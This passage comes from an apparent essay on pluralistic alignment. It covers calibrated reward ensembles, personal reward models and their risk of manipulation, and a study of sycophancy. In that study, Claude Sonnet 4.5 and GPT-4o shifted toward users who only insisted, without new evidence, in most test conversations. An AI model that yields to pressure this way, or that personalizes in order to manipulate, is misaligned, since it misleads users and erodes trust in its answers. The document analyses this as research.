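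Bahlous-Boldi and colleagues prove that the best policy for each hidden group is Pareto-optimal if the labels contain no noise. But the set of Pareto-optimal policies may also include some that match no rater's judgments. Suppose raters A and B label the same ten pairs and disagree on all of them. Any reward function agrees with exactly one of them on each pair, so every function is Pareto-optimal, including one that agrees with A on five pairs and with B on the other five.

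The assumption of noiseless labels matters if B is merely inconsistent. A function that reproduces one of B's slips passes a test that A's function fails, so it can be kept as a separate point of view. The shuffling limits this problem, because a single bad label rarely comes early enough to decide the selection.

Halpern, Procaccia and colleagues (2025), in *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment*, do not try to recover the raters' actual policies, which they note is impossible from anonymous labels. They look for a small set of reward functions, an ensemble, that reproduces how people divide on each pair:

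$$\sum_{j=1}^{k}\alpha_j\,\mathbb{1}[r_j(y_1)>r_j(y_2)] = p(y_1,y_2)$$

Each reward $r_j$ has weight $\alpha_j$, and the weights add up to 1. The left side is the total weight of the rewards that score the first answer higher, and $p(y_1,y_2)$ is the share of people who prefer that answer. If 80% of raters are like A and 20% are like B, a reward for evidence with weight 0.8 and a reward for reasoning with weight 0.2 match the raters' preference shares on every pair.

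Finding a perfect ensemble is computationally intractable in general, but a small ensemble can approximate one. Halpern and colleagues prove that the number of rewards needed for an average squared error of $\varepsilon$ grows no faster than $1/\varepsilon$, however many raters there are. Their practical method trains one reward model on the observed shares, trains the next on the remaining errors, adjusts the weights, and repeats.

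On four datasets, ensembles of two to four reward models matched the shares better than any single reward that only picks a winner for each pair. That is a weak baseline, because such a reward has a squared error of 0.04 on an 80:20 split, while an ordinary pooled reward model can predict the split exactly. The advantage of an ensemble is clearer after training. Strong training on the pooled score would make the system give A's choice almost every time. With an ensemble, the developer trains a separate language model on each reward and can then present all the answers, let the user choose a model, or pick one at random according to the weights. These options correspond to the three aims of Sorensen and colleagues.

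A calibrated ensemble represents the raters' inconsistency as if it were a different point of view. If all the raters share A's policy but choose wrongly one time in five, the ensemble must put 20% of its weight on rewards that prefer the worse answer. A system that picked models from the ensemble at random would repeat the raters' mistakes at the same rate.

Halpern and colleagues prove that a developer can remove rewards that disagree unusually often with the raters and still keep the ensemble reasonably well calibrated. This could remove rewards that represent mistakes, but it could also remove B's reward. Suppose A and B conflict on 20% of pairs and B's group is 20% of the raters. A's reward then disagrees with a randomly chosen rater 4% of the time, and B's reward disagrees 16% of the time. A cutoff at two or three times the lowest disagreement rate would remove B's reward, however consistent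 B is.

### Personal reward models

A developer could use a personal reward for each user instead of a few shared ones. Gârbacea (2026), in *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences*, argues that training on pooled preferences serves an average user who may not exist. If 60% of raters like direct answers and 40% want caveats, the system gives everyone direct answers. A user in the minority on directness, formality and level of detail gets answers that don't suit them on any of the three.

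Some personal reward models split the score into a shared part and a personal part:

$$r_i(y) = r_{\text{shared}}(y) + d_i(y)$$

A's personal part, $d_A$, would raise the score of well-cited answers, and B's, $d_B$, would raise the score of clearly reasoned ones. When these criteria favor different answers, each user gets the answer they prefer. If B is only inconsistent, the result depends on how much a few labels can change $d_B$. A method that limits their effect would keep $d_B$ near zero and give B the shared answer, while one that fits them closely would treat B's mistakes as preferences.

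Gârbacea would let systems personalize tone, length, format and technical level. Personalization on value-laden or sensitive topics would require safeguards, such as letting users see and correct what the system has learned about them. Factual accuracy and safety would be the same for everyone. A and B would then get the same medical recommendation, with more about the trials for A and more of the argument for B. This is a sensible way to handle many of their conflicts, but it does not settle which recommendation is right when strong trials and a clear argument support different ones.

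One objection is that personal models need too much data, since few of a user's ordinary comparisons reveal how that user differs from others. Gârbacea answers that systems can choose more informative questions and adapt from a few examples. She cites improvements of 15% to 30% on LaMP, a benchmark for personalized language models. But better results on such tasks may come from imitating a user's style, so they are weak evidence that a system has learned how the user judges.

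Another objection is that people's preferences are too unstable to learn from. Gârbacea responds that some preferences, such as communication style, change little, while others should change with the situation, so systems need better models of preference. This response is reasonable for people who want short answers only when they are in a hurry, but it doesn't help with a rater who scores the same greeting 10 and then 100, because there would be no stable preference to model.

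The most serious concern is manipulation. A system that knows which arguments work on a person can use them, and one that always satisfies current preferences may keep people from reconsidering their views. Gârbacea acknowledges these dangers but argues that pooled systems also influence people by making them more alike. In one study the paper cites, nearly 70% more essays stayed neutral on a contested question when their writers used language models extensively. That is a drawback of pooling, but it doesn't make individual manipulation less dangerous. Gârbacea's proposed remedies, including outside audits and deliberate exposure to other views, are mostly untested.

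Halpern and colleagues prefer a small ensemble partly because extreme personalization could create echo chambers. They are also skeptical of fixed groups because people's preferences change with context and people with the same recorded traits often disagree. Wu and Bodhwani add that predicting each user's preferences accurately does not show that a system represents disagreement in the wider population. A and B could each be satisfied with their own assistant and never learn that the other's view exists.

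### Making disagreement visible in a conversation

In *From Sycophantic Consensus to Pluralistic Repair*, Vishwarupe, Shadbolt and Jirotka (2026) argue that all three of Sorensen and colleagues' aims overlook what happens when a user pushes back. A system may give a balanced range of answers overall and still agree with whatever each user says. They want a system to state the limits of its perspective, point out conflicts between values, and change its position only for a good reason.

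Suppose the system has recommended the treatment with the better trials, and B insists on the other one without giving a new reason. The system should say that it still considers the trials stronger, but acknowledge that the argument for the other treatment is easier to follow and that some people give this more weight. If B points out a flaw in the trials, the system should reconsider. The system doesn't need to know whether B has a stable policy, because it responds to B's reasons.

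Vishwarupe and colleagues tested Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-4o, which were no longer the newest models by late 2026. In each conversation, the user made a claim involving values and then insisted on a stronger version without offering new evidence. Claude moved toward the user's view in 73% of 198 conversations, and GPT-4o in 81% of 100. Coders judged that 18% of Claude's changes of position and 11% of GPT-4o's had a principled basis.

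These figures probably make the models look worse than they were. In a third of the conversations, the user's claim was broadly correct, so moving toward it could be an improvement. The coders also had to record ambiguous cases as giving in to pressure, which makes the reported rate of principled changes more like a lower bound, though the paper calls it an upper bound.

The paper's overall score, which averaged 0.21 for Claude, also has a problem. A reply scores zero unless it states the limits of its perspective, and only 11.6% of Claude's second replies did. Since no reply can score above 1, the average should not exceed 0.116. The tendency to yield may well be real, but the study does not measure it precisely.

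The proposal also raises the question of who decides what counts as a principled reason. If the system changes its answer after hearing about a patient's own experience, a coder who accepts only published research would say that it gave in, while another coder might consider that experience a good reason. Vishwarupe and colleagues suggest reporting scores under several such standards. A and B might well need this, since they disagree about what makes an answer convincing.

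### The case for one reward model

A single reward model applies the same standard to everyone, so if an AI system treats two patients differently, an auditor can ask why and test whether the difference is justified. With a separate reward for every user, the auditor would first have to establish whether each patient's system was working as intended. Gârbacea replies that shared rules on accuracy and safety can coexist with personal style, and that pooled systems already behave inconsistently. This reply is persuasive for tone and length, but less so for questions such as how much risk is acceptable in a medical answer, which involve both values and safety.

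Some safety rules should not depend on the user. If a small group of raters preferred answers that explained how to harm other people, max-min training would give that group extra protection, and a calibrated ensemble would give it a share of the weight. Sorensen and colleagues accept that developers may exclude some answers and perspectives from the start. So even a pluralistic system needs a standard that applies to everyone, and the people who set it will sometimes overrule a minority.

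Using one reward model also takes fewer resources. The ensembles of Halpern and colleagues need a separate language model for each reward, so eight rewards mean eight models to train, test and maintain. Adapters, which are small add-ons to a shared language model, reduce the resources needed. Gârbacea cites a system that serves thousands of them from a single graphics processor. But adapters do not reduce the work of checking that each version is safe.

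A company could avoid some of this expense by keeping one reward model and putting each user's stated preferences in the prompt. Halpern and colleagues object that language models asked to adopt a viewpoint often do so inconsistently or rely on stereotypes. Gârbacea considers prompts useful for immediate needs but doubts that they change how a model reasons.

We do not know whether any developer uses several reward models for different groups of raters in a deployed system. The experiments on juries, max-min training, Pareto-optimal rewards and calibrated ensembles used existing datasets, simulated users or an imaginary platform, and none reported results from a commercial product. Companies disclose little about how they combine preference labels, so some may already use several reward models without saying so.
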